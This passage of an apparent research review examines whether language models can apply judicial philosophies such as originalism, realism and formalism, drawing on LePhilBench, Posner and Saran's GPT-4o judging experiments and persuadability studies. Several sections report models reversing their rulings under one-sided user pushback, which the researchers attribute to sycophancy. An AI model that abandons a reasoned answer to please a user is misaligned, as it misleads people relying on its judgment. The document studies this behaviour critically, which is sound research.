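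Memorisation is also a problem outside the United States. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested a model on 30 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Early experiments showed that models had memorised cases, especially heavily discussed ones, so the study switched to recent cases. According to the paper, this reduces the overlap with training data but does not eliminate it. Memorisation complicates tests of interpretive stances, because the cases in which scholars have best explained how the schools diverge, such as *Bostock*, are also the ones models are most likely to have memorised.

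Forbidding a model to use what it remembers also doesn't help much. The prompt in LePhilBench did so, apparently with little effect. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* offers the explanation that a model cannot reliably identify which parts of its knowledge date from after the event it is supposed to predict.

The same study contains the best evidence that recall may not matter much in legal forecasting. Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small model, estimated the probability that the party appealing would win in each of 100 recent Supreme Court cases. The researchers then added a system that searched for earlier evidence and removed claims the model could not have known at the time. The share of the model's reasoning that rested on leaked information, weighted by influence on the forecast, fell from 11.7% to 5.9%. Its score barely changed, from 0.815 to 0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers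 take this to mean that precedent and other earlier material are enough to predict legal outcomes.

Qwen3.5-35B may have known little beyond the fact that the Court usually reverses. The score is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast, so a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.75. The Court affirmed about a quarter of its cases in the 2024 term. If the appealing party also won three-quarters of these 100 cases, a forecaster who always said 75% would score about 0.81. A model that remembers few outcomes loses little when they are removed, and the experiment does not show what would happen to a model that remembers nine in ten.

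The renaming test in *Commit or Abstain?* is a second piece of counter-evidence, since replacing names and citations with invented ones lowered the models' scores by at most 5.7 percentage points. But those models were given a passage from an opinion that often contained enough information to work out the answer. The summaries in LePhilBench contain much less information, so a model is more likely to rely on memory.

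*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier version of the renaming test, in which GPT-4o mini replaced the names and citations but left the facts and legal reasoning unchanged. In LePhilBench, such facts alone could be enough to identify many cases.

Recall of the outcome cannot by itself produce the 11.7-point gain, because a model that relied only on recall would score exactly 50% in the paired design. But recall can still distort the gain. A model that remembers the ruling may lean towards the majority's answer when the profile points to the dissent, so the benchmark would understate the model's understanding. If the model also remembers who dissented, the benchmark may overstate it.

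### Working out who the judge is

Zheng and colleagues withheld the justices' names so that a correct prediction would have to come from the profile. But the test opinions have only fourteen authors, and a profile made up of fourteen scores, each given to two decimal places, is fairly distinctive. Many law students would think of Thomas if they saw a profile that was strongly originalist and unusually ready to abandon precedent. A model that linked the profile to Thomas and had memorised his vote could answer correctly without applying any philosophy to the case.

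A model may not even need to identify the individual judge. If it remembers that a case split six to three, with the Democratic appointees in dissent, it can get both authors' votes right just by telling whether each profile sounds like a Democratic or a Republican appointee. This requires some knowledge of which philosophies go with which party, but not of how those philosophies apply to a statute.

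The low accuracy on dissents suggests that models do not consistently identify the justices and remember their votes. If they did, they would get far more than 40.6% of the dissents right. They might do so in some cases, though, and those could account for much of the gain. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk. One check would be to ask each model to name the justice after every prediction, then compare its accuracy when the guess is right and when it is wrong. If the gain comes mainly from correctly named justices, leaving out the name did little to conceal who they were.

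### Philosophy or politics

The profile could also work by revealing a justice's politics. To test this, Zheng and colleagues removed the political dimension from the fourteen, and the gain fell only from 11.9 points to 10.1. They also gave the models one dimension at a time. Thirteen improved accuracy on their own, while the one about following precedent slightly reduced it. They conclude that the other dimensions carry useful information without the political one.

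They do, but the information may still be political, because method and party overlap so much on today's Court. Removing the word "conservative" from a description of Alito would not hide his politics if the words "originalist" and "textualist" remained. Zheng and colleagues themselves say that legal philosophy and political ideology are hard to separate cleanly.

The political dimension is also one of the two on which the annotators agreed least. If its scores are a noisy measure of a justice's politics, removing them takes away less political information than the dimension's name suggests. The small drop from 11.9 to 10.1 would then be roughly what one would expect even if the predictions depended mostly on politics.

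Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term began, so their training data could not have included the rulings. Much of the models' accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment, and less came from analysis of the particular case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

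In that last error, the models relied on politics in a narrow ruling on a technical point, where close attention to legal materials should help most. These models were older than the ones in LePhilBench and had no philosophical profiles, so newer models with profiles might do better. Still, the result shows that a forecaster can look competent by relying on politics alone, even when it can't recall the outcomes.

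Researchers could test how much of the gain in LePhilBench depends on a justice's philosophy by replacing the fourteen scores with only the party of the president who appointed the justice. If that also raised accuracy by about 12 points, the other dimensions would have added nothing the models could use.

### Invented cases and altered profiles

Zheng and colleagues suggest that future work should use unfamiliar cases and counterfactual profiles, meaning profiles that belong to no real justice. An invented case has no ruling or votes for a model to remember. With an altered profile, a researcher can change a judge's method while keeping the judge's politics the same, a comparison the real Court almost never provides.

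Imagine a town that bans the sale of "any bottled drink" within 500 feet of a school, with the stated aim of reducing how much sugar pupils consume. The town fines a corner shop for selling bottled water. On a plain textualist reading, the fine stands because bottled water is a bottled drink. A purposivist would side with the shop because water contains no sugar. Suppose also that conservatives tend to favour the business and liberals the regulator. A researcher could then give the model four profiles.

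| Profile | Winner if the model follows the method | Winner if the model follows the politics |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative textualist | Town | Shop |
| Conservative purposivist | Shop | Shop |
| Liberal textualist | Town | Town |
| Liberal purposivist | Shop | Town |

A model that ignored the profile would name the same winner in every row. The first and last rows are the most useful, because they describe familiar kinds of judge and the two explanations predict opposite votes. The researcher would also need cases where text and purpose agree, to detect a model that exaggerates the difference between the schools.

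Researchers could also test altered profiles on the 110 existing cases. They could reverse every score in the profile of the justice who wrote the majority opinion, for example turning a textualist into a purposivist and a conservative into a liberal. If the model still predicted the majority's answer, the profile probably contributed little to its earlier success with that justice. Repeating this across all the cases would roughly measure how much more the model relies on memory than on the profile.

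In these tests, experts would have to supply the correct answers for invented cases, and the cases on which they agree are likely to be simpler than those that reach the Supreme Court. Models may also do badly on the profile of a liberal textualist just because their training data describes so few such judges. A model that failed only on that profile would lack information about such judges, a smaller fault than being unable to apply textualism.

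## Experiments that tell a model to decide as a formalist or a realist

Where LePhilBench asks only for forecasts, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, put a model in the judge's place. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the papers in a criminal appeal, recorded its rulings, and then tried six ways of making it rule more like real judges, including telling it to apply a named judicial philosophy. Federal judges and law students had already decided the same appeal, so there are human rulings to compare with the model's. (Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is not Richard Posner, the former judge.)

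### A general's appeal

The appeal comes from an experiment in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), which adapted a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, the most senior officer in the Yugoslav army, had sent supplies and personnel to a Bosnian Serb force that was attacking civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The appeals court reversed in 2013 because prosecutors had not shown that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

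The outcome of the fictional version depends on that one point of law. According to the briefs in the *Online Appendix* to the experiment, both sides accept that the general did not direct his help at the crimes. He goes free if aiding and abetting requires specific direction. Otherwise, his conviction and 27-year sentence stand.

Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the precedent in the file. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regrets the bloodshed and later helps to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, an unrepentant Serb who goes on to chair a nationalist party. Their later careers have no bearing on whether they committed the crime. The precedent was either *Šainović*, which supports conviction because the appeals court rejected the specific-direction requirement, or *Vasiljević*, which supports acquittal because the court included specific direction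 in its definition of aiding and abetting.

The case had four versions, combining two defendants with two precedents, and each judge decided one version in just under an hour. A formalist's vote should depend on the precedent, while a realist's may also depend on the defendant. The difference between formalist and realist votes is clearest when the precedent favours convicting Horvat or acquitting Vuković.

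### How the judges, the students and GPT-4o ruled

Law professors surveyed by Spamann and Klöhn expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. In the original analysis of 32 federal judges, the precedent had no detectable effect, but the judges upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. Spamann and Klöhn then ran the experiment on 91 students from elite law schools. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports that the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant.

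Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version, or 100 times in all. They compared it with the students and with 31 of the judges, and mostly reported differences between the groups. The rates below are calculated from those differences.

| Version of the case | Judges upholding conviction | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat, precedent for conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Vuković, precedent for conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
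| Horvat, precedent for acquittal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković, precedent for acquittal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The largest disagreement is in the first row, where GPT-4o always upheld Horvat's conviction and most judges reversed it. Across the four versions, the precedent had a statistically significant effect on GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant did not. Posner and Saran therefore call the model a formalist, closer to the students than to the judges.

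That label needs some qualification, because GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of its runs when the precedent favoured acquittal. The precedent changed its rate of affirming by 22 percentage points, compared with about 32 for the students. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may lean towards affirming because appeals courts usually affirm. The precedent for acquittal, *Vasiljević*, was also weak. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, explain that the court neither discussed its definition at length nor rested the outcome on it. Neither precedent was strictly binding, so a careful formalist could have read *Vasiljević* and still affirmed.

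The human figures are uncertain too. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, about eight in each, so one changed vote moves a percentage by around twelve points. Three judges had voted to reverse while giving reasons for affirming, and Spamann and Klöhn corrected those votes. The strangest result, that judges upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured acquitting him, may well be due to chance.

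The judges' indifference to precedent is better supported. Spamann and colleagues gave the appeal to 299 judges in seven countries. Outside the United States they added a third precedent, a disguised version of the real ruling in Perišić's favour, which is about as strong as a precedent can be. They could still barely detect an effect of precedent, and they estimated that it was smaller than the effect of the defendant's character.

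The judges' and students' written reasons did not match their votes. GPT-4o referred to precedent in 99% of its explanations, the judges in 61% and the students in 63%. The students discussed policy in 63% of theirs, the judges in 16% and GPT-4o in none. Neither GPT-4o nor any judge or student mentioned sympathy for the defendant. The students voted like formalists but discussed policy as realists do, and the judges did the reverse, so classifying the two groups by their reasons alone would have mislabeled both.

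### Trying to make the model rule like the judges

Posner and Saran first asked GPT-4o to imagine 25 judges and predict how many would affirm. It predicted 18 for three of the versions and 17 for the fourth, Vuković with the precedent for acquittal. These predictions were close to the real judges' overall affirmance rate of about three-quarters, but they missed the variation between versions, where the real rates ranged from 40% to 100%.

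Next they told the model to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, "as this is something that real judges often consider". GPT-4o often mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt. Its rulings still did not differ significantly by defendant. Two rewordings of the instruction, one asking about regret instead of sympathy, did no better.

By one measure, though, this prompt was the most successful. Posner and Saran averaged the gap between the model's affirmance rate and the judges' over the four versions. This average was 0.21 in the original experiment, 0.23 for the prediction prompt and 0.18 for the sympathy prompt. The gap shrank because GPT-4o ignored the precedent, as the judges had, not because it responded to the defendant. The measure is also a weak test, since a program that upheld every conviction without reading the case would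 have scored about 0.22, almost the same as GPT-4o.

Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to evaluate the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, in case its role as an appeals judge was making it affirm. Precedent had a stronger effect under this prompt. The defendant also had an effect (p = 0.012), and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about once in eighty times if the defendant made no difference. They present this as the only prompt that brought the model closer to the judges in a critical way.

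Posner and Saran's own description of the result suggests the opposite. When prompted to act as a scholar, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often if the defendant was the sympathetic Horvat, whereas the judges were harder on Vuković. When another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, later showed the same pattern as the scholar, Posner and Saran called it a reversed effect. Unless they accidentally swapped the defendants when describing the scholar result, the prompt made GPT-4o sensitive to the defendant in the opposite direction from the judges. The average gap, at 0.22, was no better than before. The abstract of an earlier version, Posner and Saran (2025), *Judge AI*, said the attempts at prompting had "no success", which fits the results better. With this many prompts, one odd result could also be luck.

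In another attempt, the researchers told GPT-4o to imagine itself as a subject in a social science experiment, which might have freed it from a judge's duty to ignore sympathy. It still followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was.

### Fuller's five judges

The two remaining prompts come closest to testing stances. They draw on *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In Fuller's fictional case, starving explorers trapped in a cave throw dice to choose one of the group, then kill and eat him. After their rescue, the survivors stand trial for murder, and five judges write conflicting opinions about what the law requires.

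Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the whole article along with the appeal papers. They used the version with Horvat and the precedent for conviction, in which the model had affirmed every time. They asked it to name each fictional judge's philosophy and predict how that judge would rule on Horvat.

| Fuller's judge | Philosophy, according to GPT-4o | Ruling on the explorers | Predicted ruling on Horvat |
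|---|---|---|---|
| Truepenny | Legal positivism | Guilty | Affirm |
| Foster | Natural law | Not guilty | Reverse |
| Tatting | Legal realism | No decision | No decision |
| Keen | Strict legal positivism | Guilty | Affirm |
| Handy | Pragmatism | Not guilty | Reverse |

Legal positivists hold that what the law is depends on what recognised authorities have laid down, whatever its moral merit. Natural lawyers hold that the validity of law depends partly on moral principles. Posner and Saran find GPT-4o's labels somewhat unreliable, and instead classify Truepenny and Keen as formalists and the other three judges as realists. The predictions are sensible under this grouping.

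They then told GPT-4o to decide the appeal itself using each philosophy, which the instructions named, and to explain why its decision aligned with that approach. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time under all five philosophies. For natural law and pragmatism, this was the opposite of what it had predicted Foster and Handy would decide.

In its opinion as a realist, GPT-4o began by saying that a realist must consider the broader social, political and practical effects of a decision. It then argued that a specific-direction requirement would make it hard to prosecute people who enable war crimes from a distance, and that the precedent reflected the evolving nature of international criminal law. Posner and Saran observe that the model seems to treat a realist as someone who applies the law while explaining why it is good, whereas the realists they have in mind depart from the law when morality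 or policy calls for a different result.

This looks like collapse, and also like a gap between describing a stance and deciding under it. The evidence for the gap is weaker than it first appears, though, because GPT-4o may not have worked out what each philosophy implied for Horvat. A model could fill in the last column of the table by copying the verdicts from Fuller's article, since the last two columns match exactly. Every judge who convicted the explorers affirms, every judge who acquitted them reverses, and the one who could not decide abstains. GPT-4o even cited Tatting's indecision in the cave case as a reason to expect him to abstain again.

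The two prompts also gave GPT-4o different information. It had five complete opinions to work from when making predictions, but only the name of a philosophy when making its own decisions. A fairer comparison would supply Foster's opinion both times, asking the model first to predict Foster's ruling and then to rule as Foster. GPT-4o never predicted that a "legal realist" would reverse, because it gave that label to the judge who made no decision.

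A realist could also have good reasons to uphold this conviction. The prosecution argued in its brief that requiring specific direction would protect people who knowingly help with the gravest crimes, and a judge who cares about policy might well agree. Two in five of the real judges affirmed in this version of the case. One realist opinion upholding the conviction is therefore reasonable, but the unanimity across five philosophies suggests that the instructions had very little effect.

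Posner and Saran report the philosophy prompts only for a version in which GPT-4o had already affirmed 100% of the time. A realist prompt that slightly weakened the model's reliance on precedent might not have changed a single ruling. With the precedent for acquittal, GPT-4o's rate was between 72% and 80%, so a shift in either direction could have shown up. Using all four versions would also have tested realism more directly than any single verdict, by showing whether the realist prompt made the rulings depend more on the defendant and less on the precedent.

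### Fourteen reruns

Posner and Saran repeated the basic experiment fourteen times to see whether the behaviour of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was typical. They ran GPT-4o at two other temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) and six other models at two temperatures each. In twelve of the fourteen reruns, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The two exceptions were both runs of GPT-4.1.

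The reruns show that the default result holds across many models, but they did not include the philosophy prompts. The finding that naming a philosophy in the prompt changes nothing still comes only from GPT-4o, tested on one version of one appeal.

Some models that were closer to the students than to the judges still behaved very differently from each other. GPT-4o's average gap from the students was 0.11. Gemini 3 Pro's was 0.33, and its gap from the judges was about 0.6, so it resembled neither group. A program that always followed the precedent would have gaps of about 0.34 from the students and 0.58 from the judges. Gemini 3 Pro apparently followed the precedent almost every time, and was therefore much more formalist than the students.

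This weakens an argument that Posner and Saran rely on. They doubt that GPT-4o is a better judge than the professionals, since it rules like a student and few people think students are better judges. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument applies less well to a model that is further from the students than GPT-4o was from the judges.

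GPT-4.1's results were unstable across temperature settings. At 1.0, its average gap from the judges was only 0.07, far smaller than GPT-4o's under any prompt, and like the judges it was harder on Vuković. At 0.7, sympathy had no effect on GPT-4.1's decisions, and it tended to decide against the precedent. It is difficult to call either pattern a judicial philosophy when a small change in randomness replaces one with the other.

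Some of the newer models had input limits large enough to read the trial judgment and precedents in full. These averaged 164,000 and 37,000 words, too much for GPT-4o, so Posner and Saran had it summarise them first. The defendant's character had an effect in four of the eight reruns with the full texts, although in one of the four the effect ran in the wrong direction. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had probably removed the subtle cues about the defendant. But by their own account, those cues appear only in the briefs and the agreed facts, which GPT-4o received word for word. The summaries are more likely to have affected the role of precedent, since a ruling's main point is easier to miss in a 37,000-word opinion than in a short summary.

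### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second study in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a dispute much more typical of an American judge's work than an appeal about war crimes in Yugoslavia. Klerman and Spamann had given the same dispute to 61 federal judges for *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). A woman suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend is driving. A court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She receives all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge must decide only which state's law applies.

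The answer depends on where the case is heard. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time. The accident always happened in one of the two states, and both people always lived in the other. The researchers also varied which person was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

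GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5's decisions or the judges'.

| Court and correct law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming rule, Nebraska law (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming rule, Kansas law (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota standard, Nebraska law (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
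| South Dakota standard, Kansas law (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

Most of the judges' departures from the law came under South Dakota's standard, where Posner and Saran doubt that only one answer was correct. The standard lists several connections to weigh, including the place of the injury, and the materials describe the shared home state only as "likely" to be decisive. If judges had discretion there, some of their "errors" were legitimate judgments, and GPT-5's perfect score partly reflects its agreement with the researchers' reading of the standard. Under Wyoming's rule, where the answer is clear, 10 of 13 judges followed the law, but 13 judges are too few for a precise comparison.

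The judges may also have disliked the cap. Only 31% of them applied Kansas law, although it was the correct choice for 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that some wanted a badly injured woman to receive full compensation, which would be a kind of realism unrelated to favoring one party over the other. Both judges who avoided the cap under the Wyoming rule relied on a public policy exception. Many of the others made a mistake. In South Dakota, 17 judges applied Nebraska law when both parties had lived in Kansas, and nine of them thought the two lived in different states because the driver had moved after the accident. To reproduce these judges' votes perfectly, a model would have to reproduce their misreadings as well as their sense of justice.

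Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in 100% of its runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both scored 50%. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the two people had lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. This fixed pattern is neither formalist nor realist, and the overall score alone does not distinguish it from random guessing.

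All 21 of GPT-4o's mistakes were in South Dakota, in the versions where the standard led to the Kansas cap. In seven of the opinions it mentioned Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason for choosing Nebraska law, which none of the judges who made the same choice did. In twelve it made the judges' mistake about where the parties lived. So GPT-4o, which upheld Horvat's conviction under every philosophy, used a vague standard to reach a more generous result when it had no philosophy prompt. Its formalism in the first study may be partly due to the case, in which leniency would have helped a man who had supplied war criminals.

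The car accident would therefore have been a good case for testing a realist prompt, because a realist has an obvious reason to avoid the cap and could respectably do so under the South Dakota standard. Posner and Saran did not try one. Their only variation for GPT-5 was to tell it that it was in an experiment and that they had deliberately chosen the court, the accident's location and the parties' characters. GPT-5 still followed the law every time.

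## Originalist and living-constitutionalist prompts, and whether the stance holds under argument

In 2024, Coan and Surden ran a small simulation with Claude 3 Opus and ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 to rule as an originalist changed its vote on abortion, whereas telling the later GPT-4o to rule as a realist changed none of its decisions in the war-crimes appeal. When Coan and Surden then argued with the answers from GPT-4 and Claude, every answer changed.

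### Two questions and four prompts

Coan and Surden used two questions that the Supreme Court had recently answered. The first, from *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), was whether all bans on elective abortion before viability (when a fetus can survive outside the womb) are unconstitutional. The second, from *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), was whether to overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 decision that let universities consider race in admissions. The Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs* and ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions*.

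Each prompt told the model that it was a Supreme Court justice. It asked for a three-page opinion that opened with a yes or no, "based on the state of the law as of June 1, 2022", when the precedents protecting abortion and affirmative action were still in force. One prompt specified no method. Another asked for a liberal living constitutionalist similar to Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. A third used a single phrase to ask for originalism. The last described originalism at length. It said that original meaning is often unclear and counts as settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. It allowed the judge to turn to precedent, constitutional structure, prudence and moral reasoning where the meaning is unsettled.

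The article reports one answer from each model to each question under each prompt, sixteen in all. The two models agreed every time.

| Prompt | Are all bans before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule *Grutter*? |
|---|---|---|
| No method | Yes | No |
| Living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long | Yes | Yes (but see below) |

The last answer is uncertain. The article's table shows both models voting to overrule *Grutter* under the long prompt, but according to its text, they found the original meaning unclear and kept the precedent.

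### What the changed votes show

The short originalist prompt reversed the default answer on both questions in both models, which is evidence that the prompt steered them. Chance is unlikely to explain why both models changed in the same direction, but single answers are not enough to tell how stable any of these votes were. Coan and Surden call the simulation illustrative and say a more robust one would include the parties' briefs and hundreds or thousands of runs.

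The living-constitutionalist votes are right for that school, but they match the default votes, so they don't show whether the prompt had any effect. Coan and Surden had expected the default votes to follow precedent, because language models work by prediction and so tend to favour what is established. The date in the prompt is a simpler explanation, since the prompt told the models to apply the law as it stood when both precedents were still good law. A liberal default view would also produce these votes. A question with a conservative precedent could separate these explanations. In 2008, for example, the Court held that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home. A model that follows precedent would uphold that ruling, and a living-constitutionalist prompt could then change its vote.

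The originalist votes have a different weakness, which is that a model could produce them by knowing how conservative justices vote. They match the Court's decisions in both cases, and its best-known originalists were in the majority each time. Coan and Surden report a fairly strong consensus among academics that affirmative action is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, and suggest that the models had absorbed a correlation between originalism and political conservatism. However, Justice Thomas wrote a long originalist argument against race-conscious admissions in the affirmative action case. A model that votes with him is faithful to a leading originalist judge, even if most scholars of the subject think he has the history wrong.

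On abortion, the short and long descriptions of originalism led to opposite votes, so whoever wrote the prompt effectively decided the case. Even the 75% threshold is a choice, because Lawrence Solum, whose work the prompt cites, has suggested that the right figure is between 60% and 90%. Coan and Surden conclude that using a model moves moral and political judgment to another stage without removing it, which they call the "law of conservation of judgment". In a shorter article, *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2024), they say this judgment can move to the choice of model, the framing of the question and the interpretive instructions.

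A model still has to choose an interpretive approach when the prompt doesn't specify one. The Third Amendment bars the peacetime quartering of soldiers in a house without the owner's consent. When the two researchers asked whether it would stop a state governor from moving into someone's home, ChatGPT took "soldier" literally and answered no, while Claude relied on the amendment's broader purpose and answered yes.

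This conclusion fits the results, but someone who hopes that models will make judging more objective can partly answer it. A court could adopt one prompt for all its cases and publish it before knowing who the parties were. The prompt would still contain contestable judgments, but nobody could adjust them to favour a litigant. This safeguard would be of little use if the model dropped the stance as soon as a lawyer objected.

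### Reversed in every case

After each answer, Coan and Surden gave the model standard counterarguments. When ChatGPT voted for abortion rights as a living constitutionalist, they replied that the Constitution never mentions abortion, that judges lack the democratic legitimacy of state legislatures, and that abortion was widely illegal when the country adopted the Fourteenth Amendment. They then told it to consider these points and "rewrite your decision". Both models reversed their decisions in all eight combinations of prompt and question. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

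Brennan had heard all these objections and rejected them. The abortion laws of 1868 carry little weight for a living constitutionalist, so a model that changes its vote because of them has also abandoned the method. But some objections should change a judge's mind. An originalist who sees new evidence of what a phrase meant in 1868 may be more faithful to originalism by changing sides. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to sort the objections by whether the stance gives them weight, which this simulation did not do.

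The study also reported no control in which the researchers asked for a second look without giving any arguments. "Rewrite your decision" invites a new decision, and the models saw arguments for only one side. The format may also have mattered, because the opinion had to open with its answer and the models therefore voted before writing any reasons. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model cannot finish reasoning, giving in to pressure and correcting a real mistake behave like a single tendency to change the answer. When the model has room to reason, the two become distinct, and self-correction is the larger effect.

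### Advocates before a model judge

A larger study, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), tested models as judges between competing advocates. It used fifteen appeals that had divided real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote 1,200 short arguments for the two sides. Twenty judge set-ups, covering models of different sizes and reasoning settings, then read one argument from each side and decided how a court in the relevant country should rule. The prompt specified no interpretive stance.

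Each advocate argued both sides of the cases at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would favour each advocate half the time. The persuadability score is the distance from that 50%. If one advocate beats another in 75 of 100 trials, the score is 0.25. Average scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to 91% of the time.

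A judge can have a low score without having firm views. GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning, had the lowest average score, but it changed its ruling in 58% of trials when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 nano was apparently not telling good arguments from bad ones.

A one-sided version of the experiment most closely matches Coan and Surden's earlier simulation. Each model first decided a case without any arguments, then received an argument for the opposite result. The argument came either in a fresh prompt or, as in the earlier simulation, as a user's reply to the model's own decision. The table shows how often selected models changed sides.

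| Judge model | Fresh prompt | Reply to its own decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 76% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 29% | 88% |
| Magistral Small | 86% | 92% |

Language models therefore do not all reverse their decisions in every case. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the most informative, because the same arguments were five times as effective when they came as a reply. Most of that effect must come from the conversation, since the legal content did not change. Some of the 2024 reversals probably had the same cause, but GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern and was less likely to reverse when the earlier decision was visible.

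Larger models generally resisted one-sided arguments better than smaller ones. But *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that larger models were more likely to accept misleading legal authority, so a model that resists one-sided arguments can still be misled by a citation.

There is no human benchmark for any of these rates. Some persuasion is appropriate in cases that divided appellate judges, but Suttle and Lillis do not claim to know how much. Even the quality of the arguments is hard to establish, since two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs.

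The odds of winning were about a third lower for submissions that argued mainly from purpose than for those that argued mainly from text. Advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them, which would explain the gap without any preference in the judges. But if the judges' preference for textual arguments explains part of the gap, a purposivist prompt has to overcome that preference, and an opponent with a good textual argument could easily undo the prompt's effect.

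### Does an assigned stance resist pressure?

The judges in that experiment were defending their default views. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested assigned views, though political rather than legal ones. The researchers gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona and asked them to comment on news items, sometimes stating the user's opinion or political identity. Three other models scored each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

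The persona accounted for between 11% and 25% of the variation in the scores, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how much the user's opinion or identity shifted those scores. If stance prompts work the same way, an originalist prompt can change a model's first vote without making the model more likely to keep that vote when a user disagrees.

Longer exchanges give mixed results. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models argue assigned sides of controversial topics for 20 turns, and measured each model's position with a questionnaire after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout, but it also leaned towards support when it had no assigned side, so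 its consistency may reflect a default view. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models stopped following assigned instructions within eight rounds of conversation or eventually returned to their default responses.

A lawyer rehearsing before a simulated justice needs the stance to survive this kind of exchange. A correct first vote is not enough.

### Why originalism changed votes and realism did not

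GPT-4o upheld the general's conviction under every philosophy that Posner and Saran named, while the short originalist prompt changed every vote in the constitutional cases. The fame of the constitutional cases may explain the difference. A model can learn the originalist answer on abortion from many articles, but nobody has published the realist answer in a fictional general's appeal. Interpretive instructions don't always need famous cases to have an effect, though. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instructed five models to read written rules broadly or narrowly, and found that this guidance reduced disagreement among them.

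Knowing the relevant law also doesn't seem to make a model harder to persuade. Suttle and Lillis expected models to know American law best and Irish law least, yet in 34 of 40 comparisons the quality of the advocate mattered less in the Irish cases. They used only five cases per country, so this could reflect the choice of cases.

Clear precedent alone doesn't explain the difference, because the originalist prompt overturned abortion and affirmative-action precedents that were at least as clear as the one against the general. The difference may depend on how firmly a model holds its default answer. GPT-4o had upheld the conviction in all 25 runs of the version used for the philosophy prompts, but the constitutional cases had only one answer per prompt, which doesn't show how close those votes were. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models yielded more often when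 their original answer was wrong, and interprets this as a sign of low confidence.

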